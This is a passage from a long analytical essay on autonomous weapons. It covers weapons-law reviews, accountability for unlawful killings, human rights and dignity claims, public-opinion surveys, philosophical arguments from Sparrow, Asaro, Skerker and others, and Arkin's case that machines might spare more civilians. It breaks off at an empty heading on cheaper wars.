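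They also accept that the longer it has been since a human last gave the weapon instructions, the greater the risk of results the commander did not expect, and the less reasonable the launch becomes. For example, an army might program a weapon using observations of when civilians use a road, and the civilians might then change their habits. The old file on the Minab compound shows that out-of-date information can cause harm even when people have months to correct it.

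The duty to call off a mistaken attack is the hardest to meet. If jamming has cut the radio link, only the software can stop the weapon, and it can react only to what its sensors detect and its engineers foresaw. A commander who hears that refugees are walking into the area cannot pass this on. Schmitt and Thurnher answer that a commander who expects jamming must treat the launch as the last chance to decide. In practice, that should rule out long searches in places where people move about.

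Their best argument against a ban comes from another precaution, the duty to choose the means of attack likely to harm civilians least. The law already forbids using an autonomous weapon when a human-controlled one would do less harm, with the same chance of success and no serious risk to its operator. But if the autonomous weapon would do less harm, a ban would leave the army lawfully using the more harmful one. This argument works only if somebody can demonstrate that the autonomous weapon does less harm.

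### Reviewing software that keeps changing

Under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on protecting the victims of war, a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon or method of warfare must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The United States has not joined the treaty but still reviews the legality of its weapons. Its policy is to review autonomous weapons before formal development and again before deployment.

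According to Schmitt and Thurnher, US Air Force lawyers ask whether a specific rule bans the weapon, whether it causes needless injury, and whether attackers can direct it at a military target. They consider the weapon's intended use, not every possible misuse. They generally leave out proportionality and precautions, because those depend on the particular attack. A weapon can therefore pass its review and still be unlawful to use in a given town. Schmitt and Thurnher doubt that the reviews will restrict autonomous weapons as a class.

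Any significant modification requires a new review. It is fairly easy to see which changes to a rifle are significant, but harder with image-recognition software. Engineers might retrain a weapon on new pictures because the enemy has changed its camouflage, and the new version might find more tanks but start to mistake some buses for troop carriers. A lawyer comparing the two versions would see no obvious difference. To catch the error, the army would have to repeat its tests after each update. If updates arrive every week and testing takes months, it must either deploy untested software or fight with an old version.

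A weapon that kept learning during a mission would be worse, because nobody would have reviewed the version that fired. Armies can avoid this by freezing the software before launch, and a state could require that now, without a treaty. Outsiders would still have trouble checking compliance, because each state reviews its own weapons and Article 36 does not oblige it to publish the results.

### Who answers for an unlawful killing

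Suppose an autonomous drone kills a family. A soldier who did this on purpose would be guilty of a war crime, but the drone has no intentions, and the officer who launched it may have meant it to attack a truck. *Filling the Empty Box*, an essay from the European Society of International Law (ESIL), explains that international criminal law requires a guilty state of mind, which may be impossible to establish in anyone when a weapon behaves unpredictably.

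Schmitt and Thurnher call this a false premise, because a human decides how to program the weapon and when to launch it. Someone who programs it to commit war crimes is responsible for them. If a weapon cannot tell civilians from fighters, an operator who sends it into an area where the two mix commits the crime of indiscriminate attack. Commanders are responsible too if they knew or should have known about the crime and failed to prevent or punish it.

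That deals with malicious and reckless people, but not with the careful officer who launches a well-tested weapon that then does something nobody could have foreseen. Nobody has committed a crime there, but neither has a pilot who bombs the wrong house after a reasonable mistake, so autonomy enlarges an existing gap more than it creates a new one. How much it enlarges the gap depends on how opaque the weapon is, since an officer who barely understood it can more easily claim not to have foreseen what it would do. Courts could close much of that loophole by treating the launch of a poorly understood weapon as reckless in itself.

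Command responsibility makes commanders liable for crimes committed by their subordinates. It is of limited use when a machine causes the harm, because a machine cannot commit a crime. A prosecutor would have to charge the commander over their own decision to launch or over the conduct of a human operator.

Victims might sue the manufacturer instead, but Human Rights Watch sees legal obstacles there too. They are considerable in the United States, where the Supreme Court ruled in 1988 that a contractor is generally not liable for a design defect if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the contractor disclosed the dangers it knew about.

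In principle, state responsibility fills the gap, because a state is responsible for violations by its armed forces whether or not anyone can prove that a particular soldier intended them. But victims usually depend on that same state to admit the violation and pay. The US military rejected Barakat's claim over the Barisha strike, which a human commander had ordered. Human Rights Watch correctly argues that victims have a right to a remedy and often do not get one. A rule requiring human control would make it easier to identify who made the decision, but it would not give victims a court that could hear their claims.

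### What human rights law adds

The laws of war apply only in armed conflict, but police forces could buy these weapons too. The right to life requires police to use force only when it is necessary and proportionate, and lethal force only as a last resort to protect life. Human Rights Watch argues that an autonomous weapon could not talk a person into putting down a knife. That may not remain true, since software can already hold a conversation. The group's better argument is that people may panic in front of an armed machine, and that it may mistake their fear for a threat.

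The UN Human Rights Committee, which interprets the main treaty on civil and political rights, has stated that fully autonomous lethal weapons must never be used to police an assembly. Its comments carry authority but, unlike the treaty, do not bind states. In war, the right to life adds much less to the legal case, because a killing is normally "arbitrary" only if it breaks the laws of war, so the argument again depends on distinction and proportionality.

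Human Rights Watch argues that killing by machine undermines human dignity, because a machine cannot understand the value of the life it takes and reduces its victims to data. Dignity underlies all human rights law, but the laws of war let armies kill unsuspecting enemy soldiers with artillery, so a lawyer would have to explain on moral grounds why an algorithm is different.

The strength of the privacy claim depends on the weapon. Human Rights Watch expects that building and using AI weapons would require mass surveillance, and Privacy International's *Data and Privacy in Autonomous Weapons Systems* argues that they rely on large-scale collection of personal data. This is persuasive for a drone that finds people by their face or phone, but much less so for one that recognises radars. The privacy claim also applies to decision-support systems like Lavender, which a privacy rule limited to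 autonomous weapons would not cover.

### Whether existing law is enough

Both sides agree that the laws of war apply to autonomous weapons but disagree about whether those laws are enough. At UN talks in November 2026, according to the legal news service Jurist, Russia said that existing law governs these weapons, while the United States preferred voluntary norms to treaty prohibitions. Most participating governments thought the laws of war were not written for automated targeting.

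The case for relying on existing law is stronger than its association with two large military powers might suggest. The rules are general so that they can cover weapons nobody had imagined when states wrote them. Commanders may not launch a weapon if they cannot predict its behavior well enough to obey the rules. The worst weapons are therefore already unlawful to use, and a treaty that went further would ban some that can be used lawfully. Governments can add detail through policy, which is quicker to write and revise than a treaty. A 2012 Pentagon directive, which Schmitt and Thurnher describe, allowed human-supervised weapons to defend bases and vehicles against sudden attacks but not to select humans as targets, and required senior officials to approve exceptions.

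A government can grant itself exceptions to its own policy, or cancel it. The legal standard also leaves a lot of room for interpretation. One army might let a weapon fire at a target identified with 70 per cent confidence, another might require 95, and both could call their choice reasonable. Outsiders are unlikely to see either number. A flat rule against targeting people would be easier to check, at least by looking at what a weapon's makers designed and advertised it to do. But it would not restrain a government that already ignores the duty to spare civilians.

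### Testing the public conscience

The Martens Clause seems to offer advocates a shortcut, because they can argue that autonomous weapons may already be unlawful if the public finds them abhorrent. The clause first appeared in an 1899 treaty. The version in Additional Protocol I keeps civilians and combatants under the protection of "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience" in cases that treaties do not cover.

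Schmitt and Thurnher answer that the clause only fills gaps, and that treaties now leave few. They consider it extremely unlikely that a weapon could satisfy every other rule and fail this one. The International Court of Justice viewed the clause more favorably in its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, calling it an effective way to address rapid changes in military technology. But the Court stopped short of finding nuclear weapons unlawful in every circumstance. Since decades of public revulsion did not settle whether those weapons are unlawful, opinion polls probably won't settle it for autonomous weapons. Advocates have a stronger case when they use the clause to argue for a new rule than when they use it to prove that one already exists.

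Advocates need to know what the public thinks. In 2013 the political scientist Charli Carpenter surveyed Americans and found that about 55 per cent opposed autonomous weapons (cited in Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka, *Algorithmic Aversion?*). Serving personnel and veterans were even more opposed than civilians, according to Good Authority. In December 2018 Ipsos polled people in 26 countries for the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots and found that 61 per cent opposed these weapons and 22 per cent supported them, Human Rights Watch (2019) reported.

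Simple questions of this kind record a first reaction. Michael Horowitz, a political scientist, tested how firm that reaction was by telling some respondents that autonomous weapons were more effective than the alternatives or would protect US troops. Support rose, and Horowitz concluded that opinion was still too malleable to support the claim that the weapons violated the public conscience. Carpenter objected on the blog Duck of Minerva (2016) that the experiment was the wrong way to measure conscience. Horowitz (2016) answered in *Building social science knowledge on public attitudes and autonomous weapons* that the experiment tested how context changes attitudes and was not meant to measure conscience directly. Telling people that a weapon will save their own soldiers invites them to think about interests rather than right and wrong, but governments would tell them exactly that in a real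 war. Horowitz used a convenience sample and did not test a version in which the weapons were worse than the alternatives, though his respondents, like Carpenter's, were opposed when given no prompting.

Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka then tested which objections matter. They gave 999 Americans a story about a UN-mandated operation against insurgents, in which a commander chooses between a remote-controlled drone and an autonomous one. They varied the risk of hitting the wrong target. *Algorithmic Aversion?* reports that most people disliked the autonomous drone at first, but support shifted quickly towards it when its risk of error was even slightly lower. Stating that an officer would be responsible for any civilian deaths made no clear difference, and the study found only limited evidence that concern for dignity drove opposition. Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support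 the usage of autonomous weapons?* describes a later experiment in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China, which found similar reactions to risk in all four countries and higher overall support in China.

The largest recent survey is even less favourable to campaigners. In *Beyond Killer Robots*, Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026) asked 9,000 people in nine countries in January 2026 how appropriate they found six military uses of AI. Respondents in every country rated a system that destroys enemy units without human intervention as the least appropriate, but its average score fell below the midpoint of the seven-point scale only in Britain, where it was 3.89. People who thought AI was good for society were much more willing to accept such a system. Those who believed machines should never make life-and-death decisions were less willing, but this link was only about a quarter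 as strong.

That does not prove that opinion has softened since the Ipsos poll. The countries and questions differed, and Jungherr and colleagues described a "defense system" attacking "enemy units", which sounds more acceptable than a robot that hunts people. American polling from the same year suggests the opposite. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, reported that three quarters of 2,200 adults polled in March supported limits on AI surveillance and autonomous weapons. At the time, the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic were in a public dispute over those uses. People can support limits without wanting a ban, and a poll taken during such a dispute may not predict their views a year later.

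*Morally opposed?* (Horowitz and Maxey, 2026) argues that the stability of these attitudes depends on how much moral conviction lies behind them, and on whether people object to the weapon itself or to its results. The experiments suggest that results matter a great deal. Advocates can truthfully say that the public is uneasy about machines killing without human control, but not that the public would still object if the machines made fewer mistakes than soldiers.

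### Where a new rule would change the law

On the arguments so far, existing law treats the main cases roughly as follows.

| Weapon and use | Existing law | What a new rule could add |
|---|---|---|
| Anti-personnel weapon for towns that cannot tell civilians from fighters | Unlawful in itself | A clearer ban that is easier to enforce |
| Autonomous weapon carrying a biological agent | Unlawful because of what it carries | Nothing |
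| Weapon that recognises tanks but not civilian vehicles | Lawful for a short time in an empty desert, unlawful on a shared road | Fixed limits on area and duration |
| Ship's anti-missile gun | Lawful if the crew keeps it from firing on civilian aircraft | Very little |
| Weapon that attacks people and reliably spares civilians, the wounded and those surrendering | Lawful if its commander also respects proportionality and precautions | A ban |
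| Software that proposes targets to a human | Lawful, though each attack must follow the rules | Duties to check targets and keep records |

A treaty limited to autonomous weapons would not cover the last row, so an advocate mainly worried about the strikes in Gaza, Iran and Somalia should ask for something else or something more.

A new rule would change the law most for anti-personnel weapons that can accurately identify lawful targets. Until engineers build such a weapon, campaigners and their opponents can agree that many anti-personnel weapons are unlawful to use and argue only about enforcement. If engineers do build one, objections based on distinction will not apply to it, and anyone who still wants it banned will have to explain what is wrong with a machine that kills only people a soldier could lawfully kill.

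## Making and testing the moral case

Some moral objections to autonomous weapons do not depend on the machine making mistakes. Skerker, Purves and Jenkins, in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, call such objections deontological. They count against a weapon even if it would win a just war with the fewest deaths among civilians and soldiers on both sides.

Armies already kill people they cannot see. Gunners fire shells at map coordinates, an officer launches a cruise missile at a building 1,000 kilometres away, and a buried mine explodes under whoever steps on it. A useful test of each argument against military AI is whether it also condemns these weapons, and whether its author would accept that. Condemning anti-personnel mines is easy, since most states have already renounced them. Condemning artillery and cruise missiles would mean condemning most modern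 warfare, which a pacifist may be happy to do but a campaigner for a treaty on autonomous weapons usually isn't.

### Whom to blame

The best-known argument is about responsibility. The Australian philosopher Robert Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, imagines an autonomous aircraft that bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons. Nothing has malfunctioned. The machine knew they were surrendering and had a reason to kill them, perhaps that guarding prisoners would cost too much. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge. The argument runs:

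1. An army may use a weapon only if it is normally possible to hold someone justly responsible for the deaths it causes.
2. If a machine really chooses its own targets, it is unfair to blame its programmers for those choices.
3. It is also unfair to blame the commander who sent it into battle.
4. Blaming the machine makes no sense.
5. So armies may not use machines of this kind.

The programmers may have warned the army that the machine could attack the wrong people, and a machine that learns from experience will make choices they could not predict. Sparrow compares blaming them to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home. The commander ordered the deployment but did not control the choice of target. The machine itself could be punished only if it could really suffer. But a machine that could suffer would have moral claims of its own, so sending it to war in place of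 a soldier would not spare anyone.

Sparrow thinks child soldiers create the same gap in responsibility. They make their own decisions, so the adults who command them are not fully in control, but the children are too young to be held responsible for what they do.

The argument depends heavily on the claim that someone must be answerable. Sparrow argues that killing enemies when nobody will answer for their deaths treats them "like vermin", and that grieving relatives are entitled to know who was responsible and why. Every war includes some accidental deaths for which nobody is to blame. Sparrow objects only to weapons that typically cause such deaths.

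Sparrow accepts artillery because an officer who orders a bombardment accepts the risk that shells will land off target and remains responsible if they do. He also sees no new ethical problem in missiles with limited autonomy over their route or target. But he condemns anti-personnel mines because nobody takes responsibility for deciding whom they kill. An officer who lays a minefield also accepts a known risk, so Sparrow has to explain why accepting a risk makes the artillery officer responsible but not the minelayer, or the commander who launches an autonomous weapon.

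Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, use the example of child soldiers to argue against him. The Lord's Resistance Army, a rebel group in central Africa, abducted children and made them kill. Simpson and Müller have no doubt that Joseph Kony, who led the group, and the adults who helped him arm the children and lead them into action are responsible for those killings. Giving a weapon to someone who lacks the competence to use it is negligent, even if that person is nearly competent. The same would be true of generals and ministers who deployed a nearly autonomous robot.

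That seems right about reckless commanders. But when a careful army's well-tested weapon kills a civilian, Simpson and Müller argue that possibly nobody is to blame, and that this can be acceptable. If an engineer builds a bridge to a sensible standard and a once-in-300-years flood destroys it, the deaths are nobody's fault. A company that sells a useful malaria drug may owe compensation to a patient who hallucinates, even though it did nothing wrong by selling the drug. For weapons, they want public authorities to set how reliable they must be. Officials would be to blame for failing to regulate, engineers for building below the standard, and commanders for using the weapon outside its limits.

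Others try to keep a responsible person in every case. In *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, Schulzke argues that the military chain of command already distributes responsibility and can do so for robots. In *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, Champagne and Tonkens suggest that a person of sufficiently high standing could accept "blank check" responsibility for whatever the machine does. Punishing that person would be less unfair because they had volunteered. But the volunteer still could not tell a victim's family why the machine targeted their relative.

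There is also disagreement about whether any weapon has the kind of autonomy Sparrow's argument needs. *The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Blog of the APA, 2022) argues that robots inherit their goals from people and so can malfunction but cannot commit war crimes. Michael Robillard's *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* also denies that these weapons are wrong in principle. As Skerker and colleagues summarise his view, the machine only carries out conditional orders that its designers wrote earlier. Sparrow concedes part of this in *Robots and respect* (2016), where he suspects that the responsibility argument needs a demanding idea of autonomy and expects that some weapons in development will have no agency at all. For those weapons, the comparison with artillery holds and the commander is responsible.

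The practical worry is harder to dismiss. MINT Lab reports computer scientist Thomas Hellström's prediction that people will increasingly blame the weapon itself because doing so is convenient. MINT Lab adds that an institution has little reason to close a responsibility gap that protects it. Even if a commander deserves the blame, the army may find it easier to announce a software fault.

### Killing by procedure

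Kyle Bogosian, who served in a field artillery unit, thinks philosophers misunderstand how soldiers kill. In a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, he describes an artillery strike in which nobody stops to consider whether the killing is moral. An observer or officer in the field asks for fire on an enemy position, perhaps relying on intelligence that other people analysed. A fire direction centre checks the coordinates to avoid hitting civilians or friendly troops, then sends the firing angle to the gun crews, who fire.

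Infantry also often fire at positions rather than at individuals, and they memorise rules of engagement, which Bogosian calls an algorithm for when to use deadly force. When innocent people die, he says, the blame often falls on a commander who had bad procedures in place, just as it would fall on the engineer or programmer of an autonomous weapon. If killing by machine is wrong because no individual deliberates or bears the whole responsibility, then killing by soldiers is "not really any better".

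This is a useful correction from someone who has done the work, though it is one person's account. Bogosian also disclosed that he had just started a research proposal for the US Army Research Office, and said this had not changed his opinions. MacIntosh (2017) reaches a similar view with a different argument, comparing deploying a robot to sending a soldier into battle or a lawyer into a trial. In each case, someone acts through an agent they do not directly control.

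But the artillery procedure involves many people who could refuse. An observer who sees children run into the street can cancel the request, and a crew that learns it is shelling a hospital can stop loading, though they may rarely do so. People can interrupt a procedure on grounds of conscience, whereas software will interrupt an attack only for reasons its designers gave it or it picked up in training. Bogosian's comparison therefore weakens the claim that soldiers deliberate over each death more than it weakens the claim that somebody should be able to.

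### Killing for the right reasons

Most objections to autonomous weapons depend on faults that better engineering might fix. In *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons*, Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015) looked for objections that would remain. One is that robots cannot exercise moral judgement, because somebody would first have to reduce it to rules, and nobody can. They cite the philosopher John McDowell, who held that mechanically applying any moral code, however subtle, will seem wrong in some cases.

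Philosophical Disquisitions' *Should we stop killer robots* (2015), a blog post by the philosopher John Danaher, answers that a machine could learn from large numbers of examples without anyone writing the rules down. Engineers now build most AI systems this way, so the argument from rules is weaker than it was in 2015. Purves and his co-authors have another argument, which does not depend on how anyone programs the machine:

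1. People who kill in war should do so for the right reasons.
2. Acting for a reason requires mental states such as beliefs and desires, which machines lack.
3. So an autonomous weapon cannot kill for the right reasons, even when it kills the right person.
4. This is a serious moral reason against deploying it, although other considerations can outweigh it.

The idea that reasons matter is old in the just war tradition, the body of thought about when and how war can be moral. Augustine and Aquinas both cared about a soldier's state of mind as well as his conduct. Purves and colleagues support the idea with two imaginary soldiers. One is a sociopath who obeys every rule but is unmoved by killing people. The other hates an ethnic group and enlists to kill its members, but attacks only lawful targets. If it would be wrong to fill an army with such men, something besides good behaviour must matter.

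In this respect, a machine is like the sociopath but not the racist, since it hates nobody. Skerker and colleagues, two of whom helped to write the 2015 paper, now admit that the argument "cuts both ways". A machine that cannot act for good reasons cannot act for bad ones either, so if most soldiers killed from evil motives, the argument would favour replacing them. Bogosian's account suggests that many soldiers act mainly from training and a wish to protect themselves and their unit. It is unclear whether those count as the right reasons, and no one has surveyed soldiers' motives well enough to say how often soldiers act from worse ones.

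Artillery and cruise missiles pass the consistency test fairly easily. A shell makes no choices, so the officer who orders it fired supplies the reasons, good or bad. Mines are a harder case. An ordinary mine makes no choices either, but a future mine that could recognise civilians and spare them would be choosing whom to kill without the right reasons. Purves and colleagues accept that their objection applies only to the smarter mine. They add that the ordinary mine's failure to distinguish civilians is also a moral fault, and that one must weigh the two faults against each other. That is reasonable, but it means their argument alone is not enough to establish which mine is worse.

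### Dignity and respect

Arguments from dignity start with the person who dies. Asaro (2012), in *On Banning Autonomous Lethal Systems*, puts the central claim as a duty:

1. Nobody should use lethal force unless a human has determined, in that particular case, that it is morally and legally legitimate.
2. An autonomous weapon starts an attack without such a determination.
3. So soldiers and states have a duty not to give machines that authority.

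One part of the argument is that laws protecting life are written for people to interpret. Someone facing punishment can question whether a rule fits their case and appeal to human reason, but nobody can make that appeal to a weapon. Christof Heyns, the UN expert who called for national moratoria in 2013, made a related argument that machines should not have power over life and death because they "lack morality and mortality", according to JURIST's *UN rights expert calls for ban on lethal autonomous robotics* (2013). He told the Human Rights Council that taking a life deserves at least "some deliberation", according to UN News' *UN human rights expert urges global pause in creation of robots*. Heyns distinguished autonomous weapons from armed drones, where a human still decides to use force.

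Sharkey (2018), in *Autonomous weapons systems, killer robots and human dignity*, reviews criticisms of this argument, including that of the German philosopher Dieter Birnbacher, who replies that autonomous weapons pose no special threat to dignity. Soldiers under bombardment cannot plead with the gun crew, who will never know who they are. Their deaths may be slower and more painful than death from an accurate robot. If dignity requires the killer to consider the victim as an individual, the use of long-range weapons has violated it for more than a century.

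Asaro's duty can avoid this objection if "in each and every case" means every attack rather than every victim, since somebody does decide on each artillery strike and cruise missile launch. But then a commander could claim to have made the required decision when launching an autonomous weapon at a known group of soldiers in an empty desert. The duty would forbid mines and long searches for unknown targets, but it would not clearly forbid every use of autonomous weapons. If the phrase means every victim, the duty forbids all uses of autonomous weapons and most artillery.

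Sparrow's 2016 paper is the most careful attempt to explain what is disrespectful about these weapons. It starts from Thomas Nagel's *War and Massacre* (1972), which argued that whatever we do to other people intentionally, even in war, we must do to them as persons. Sparrow builds on this as follows:

1. Killing in war is compatible with respect only if an interpersonal relationship exists between the killer and the person killed.
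2. When a machine decides whom to attack, that relationship is missing, because in an important sense nobody decides that the target should die.
3. So using the machine fails to respect the enemy's humanity, however accurate it is.

Sparrow then applies a version of the consistency test himself. An officer who launches a cruise missile at a set of coordinates probably does not know who is there. Someone who plants a roadside bomb cannot know whom it will kill, because that is not yet settled. If these people can stand in the right relationship to their victims, so can a commander who uses a robot as a tool. The argument against robots works best if the robot itself does the killing, and Sparrow doubts that a machine can do so if it is not a moral agent.

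He falls back on convention. What counts as mutilating a corpse varies between societies, but every army that does it shows contempt for the dead, even though the dead feel nothing. He argues that, likewise, most people already feel that sending a robot to kill someone expresses contempt, which makes it disrespectful and gives states good reason to ban it. He calls the standard of respect "essentially conventional" and admits that this makes the case much weaker than critics might prefer.

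Sparrow's appeal to convention makes the case depend on what people think. He relied on a survey that found strong hostility to these weapons, but in later experiments by Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka, many Americans accepted them if they were slightly more accurate. This suggests that the objection is weaker than the one to desecrating corpses, which people would not usually drop for such a small gain. Sparrow could reply that moral argument and a treaty can strengthen a convention, as they did with chemical weapons. Skerker and colleagues are not persuaded by such comparisons, because poison gas and napalm cause gratuitous suffering, whereas a robot may fire the same missile as a pilot.

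#### What soldiers agree to

Skerker and his co-authors offer a replacement that does not depend on public feeling:

1. Soldiers may kill each other because each side gives up its right not to be attacked, and gains the same permission in return.
2. People can give up such a right only to someone who can bear duties and understand the value of a life.
3. A machine cannot do this, because it has no projects of its own and no sense that it will die.
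4. A soldier's permission to attack does not include permission to hand the choice of target to such a machine.
5. So an autonomous weapon wrongs even the enemy soldiers it is supposed to kill.

They compare this to a client who lets an accountant see her private papers but has not agreed to let the accountant send them to another firm. They also distinguish autonomous weapons from guns and long-range missiles. A person chooses the target of a rifle or a cruise missile on a fixed course, and a missile officer can understand the gravity of that choice from any distance.

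This is the clearest answer to the consistency test, but it has an odd result. Skerker and colleagues grant that an unsophisticated autonomous weapon is only a means by which a person kills. Their argument therefore rules out a robot that carefully tells fighters from people surrendering, but may not rule out a crude one that fires at any warm body, though other arguments would. They also model volunteers, who can be said to accept the terms when they enlist, and leave aside the harder case of conscripts. Some philosophers deny that soldiers fighting an unjust war have any permission to kill.

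### Turning people into data

The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots uses the phrase "digital dehumanisation" for the process of reducing people to data and then acting on the data in ways that harm them. As an argument against killing, it goes roughly like this:

1. A machine can respond to people only as data, such as a heat pattern, a face or a phone's movements.
2. Killing someone because their data match a pattern ignores everything else about them.
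3. Treating a person that way denies their humanity.
4. So nobody should kill people on the basis of a machine's match.

*Crimes of Dispassion* (Renic and Schwarz, 2023) adds that autonomous weapons dehumanise the people who use them as well as their targets. Official authorisation and routine already make killing easier, and the paper argues that the technology strengthens both, in "a technification that erodes moral constraints". If so, some of the damage should show up in how soldiers behave. Researchers could test this, for example, by comparing how often officers reject a target when it is presented as a score and when it is described in an analyst's written report.

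Bogosian's artillery unit is a problem for this argument too. Map coordinates contain even less information about the people at a location than a drone's camera captures. A campaigner can answer that gunners aim at a place where they believe there are soldiers, and do not sort people into those who may live and those who may die. That is a fair answer, but it changes the objection from using data to classifying people, which human soldiers also do, by uniforms and weapons. The worst case seems to be killing someone because of a statistical resemblance that neither the victim nor the person ordering the attack could explain. Renic and Schwarz do not need to defend artillery, because they object to systematic killing, whether by people or machines.

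### When the soldier makes more mistakes

Danaher's post gives a good test case for these arguments. A soldier has sound moral judgement but is slow and often misidentifies targets, so 20 per cent of his attacks are on people he shouldn't attack. A machine cannot act for moral reasons, but only 5 per cent of its attacks are on the wrong target.

The machine could do better without understanding anything about morality. Purves and his co-authors distinguish mistakes about what is right from mistakes about facts, such as taking a camera for a gun, and mistakes in carrying out a decision, such as firing too late. Faster processing and better sensors reduce the last two kinds. This doesn't refute the critics, who also object to the machine's 95 correct attacks, but they now have to say whether their objection justifies accepting 15 more wrongful attacks.

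- The right-reasons argument survives but probably loses. Its authors say that significantly fewer mistakes could outweigh it.
- The responsibility argument is an absolute condition, so in principle it survives any error rate. In practice, a commander who knows from testing that the machine errs 5 per cent of the time has accepted a known risk, much like the artillery officer whom Sparrow holds responsible.
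- Asaro's duty also survives, because it forbids the delegation whatever the results. A defender has to accept the additional deaths or allow an exception.
- The argument from what soldiers agree to still implies that the machine wrongs every soldier it kills. Skerker and his co-authors decline to say whether that outweighs the lives saved.
- Sparrow's argument from respect depends on whether people would still find the machine contemptuous once they knew it made fewer mistakes. The experiments suggest that many would not.
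- Digital dehumanisation survives as a complaint about how the machine chooses. It becomes harder to press on behalf of the 15 people whom the soldier would have attacked by mistake.

Sparrow objects to this whole way of counting. When innocent lives are at stake, he suggests, the proper standard may be perfection. A soldier who negligently kills two civilians for every ten combatants cannot excuse himself by saying that others kill three. We can demand that a soldier never do this, even though soldiers fail, whereas we know in advance that the machine will do it. The objection is strong when the machine is compared with careless or cruel soldiers, but weaker when it is compared with Danaher's soldier, who makes honest mistakes that his commander also knows in advance he will make.

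Civilians in the area might prefer robots to human soldiers. Sparrow thinks their consent would mean little, because an army that offers a choice between robots and badly trained 19-year-olds is threatening them either way. He is right that their consent would not authorise the attack, but their preference is still evidence about which danger is smaller.

Simpson and Müller would permit the machine on two conditions: it must expose enemy civilians to less risk than an all-human force would, and the risk must be as low as technology allows. The error rate per attack is not enough to show whether civilians face less risk, because the number of attacks also matters. If the machine let the army attack 400 targets instead of 100, a 5 per cent error rate would produce 20 wrongful attacks, as many as the soldier made. With more than 400 attacks, civilians would face more wrongful attacks than before,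 even though each attack was less likely to be wrongful.

### When a human approves the target

Decision-support systems leave the final choice to a person, so some of these arguments do not apply to them. The officer who approves a strike can bear duties, can have an interpersonal relationship with the target, and has the enemy's permission to attack if any soldier does. The public's dislike of robots that kill may not extend to software that helps an officer choose.

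In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow extends his responsibility argument to AI that informs a human's decision to fire. He considers a fighter pilot who relies on a display that uses AI to mark other aircraft as friend or foe, and asks whether we can still hold the pilot responsible if the display is wrong. He also expects the requirement for human approval to be temporary, because approval slows a weapon down and needs a radio link that an enemy can jam.

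The right-reasons argument applies in part, because an officer has beliefs and motives, but his only reason for thinking that a man is a fighter may be the system's recommendation. MINT Lab describes research by Brett Karlan on a less obvious danger, that people who use opaque software can act against their considered values while believing they are following them. Asaro's duty is easy to satisfy on paper, since a human approves every strike, but the Israeli officer who gave each of Lavender's selections about 20 seconds had hardly determined that each killing was legitimate.

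Of the moral arguments, digital dehumanisation applies most fully to software like Lavender, which would have reduced people in Gaza to a score whether a human or a drone acted on the result. Advocates concerned mainly with such software will find that argument, and Asaro's demand for a real human judgement, more useful than arguments about robots that choose their own targets. The same reasoning would also cover police or welfare software that acts on a person's profile, although courts can usually reverse the harm in those cases.

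## Weighing lives saved against wars made likelier

If autonomous weapons would kill fewer people than soldiers do, a successful campaign against them would lead to more deaths. Supporters of the weapons think they would reduce deaths because machines do not panic or take revenge, and because an army that sends machines can keep its soldiers out of danger. Campaigners answer that nobody has demonstrated this, and that weapons that save lives in each battle could still increase total deaths if they led to more wars, especially a nuclear war.

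### Soldiers without fear or revenge

The roboticist Ronald Arkin starts from how badly people behave in war. *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010) cites a 2006 survey of American soldiers and marines in Iraq. About 10 per cent said they had mistreated civilians, by hitting or kicking them or by needlessly damaging property. About 17 per cent thought troops should treat every civilian as an insurgent. Forty-five per cent of soldiers and 60 per cent of marines did not agree that they would report a comrade who had injured or killed an innocent person.

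Arkin thinks machines could do better than human soldiers. They do not have to protect themselves, so they can hold fire when they are unsure of a target, and they feel no fear or anger. They may carry sensors that people lack, such as radar that sees through walls, and they can combine information from many sources faster than a person could. They could avoid "scenario fulfilment", the tendency under stress to make new facts fit an old belief, which may have contributed to the *Vincennes* disaster. A robot serving beside soldiers could also report their crimes.

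Much of this is plausible, but it addresses only some of the reasons civilians die. Arkin's own list includes revenge and recklessness, but also ethnic cleansing, the punishment of whole populations and killing that helps win the war. The last three are often policies. A robot might protect civilians from a vengeful private, but not from a government that wants them dead, unless engineers let it refuse orders. One objection Arkin lists to his own view is that the military may be reluctant to allow this.

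Human weakness also saves some lives. Arkin cites a Second World War study in which only 15 per cent of the men interviewed had fired at the enemy during an engagement, though historians have since questioned that figure. If many soldiers do hold their fire, machines that fire without hesitation would kill more enemy soldiers, even if they killed fewer civilians.

A simpler version of the argument relies on precision. A weapon that lands within a metre of its target needs a smaller warhead than one that may miss by fifty, and a drone that can watch a house for hours gives its operators more time to notice children. Arkin (2013), in *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant*, notes that Human Rights Watch has called for precision-guided weapons in cities, and thinks this contradicts its call for a ban on autonomous ones. But precision helps only if the army has chosen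 the right target, and the strike on the school in Minab hit the point it was aimed at. Armies may also use greater precision to attack crowded places they would once have left alone.

Researchers could test Arkin's claim by showing soldiers and software the same recordings from real missions, including some of surrendering or wounded people, and comparing their mistakes. A field trial would have to compare similar missions under the same rules of engagement, and count all civilian deaths as well as deaths per attack. The Somalia records don't allow this comparison because the rules changed shortly before the software arrived.

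Arkin does not claim to have such evidence. His laboratory, with US Army funding, tested a prototype only in simulation, and he counts distinguishing fighters from civilians among the "daunting problems" that remain. He expects the machines to suit narrow tasks in wars between states long before they suit counterinsurgency. He sees no fundamental scientific barrier. *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (Heller, 2023) likewise challenges the claim that machines can never obey the laws of war because they lack human understanding and compassion. But Arkin, despite his reputation as an opponent of the campaigners, also supports a moratorium until the weapons meet international standards.

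### Cheaper wars

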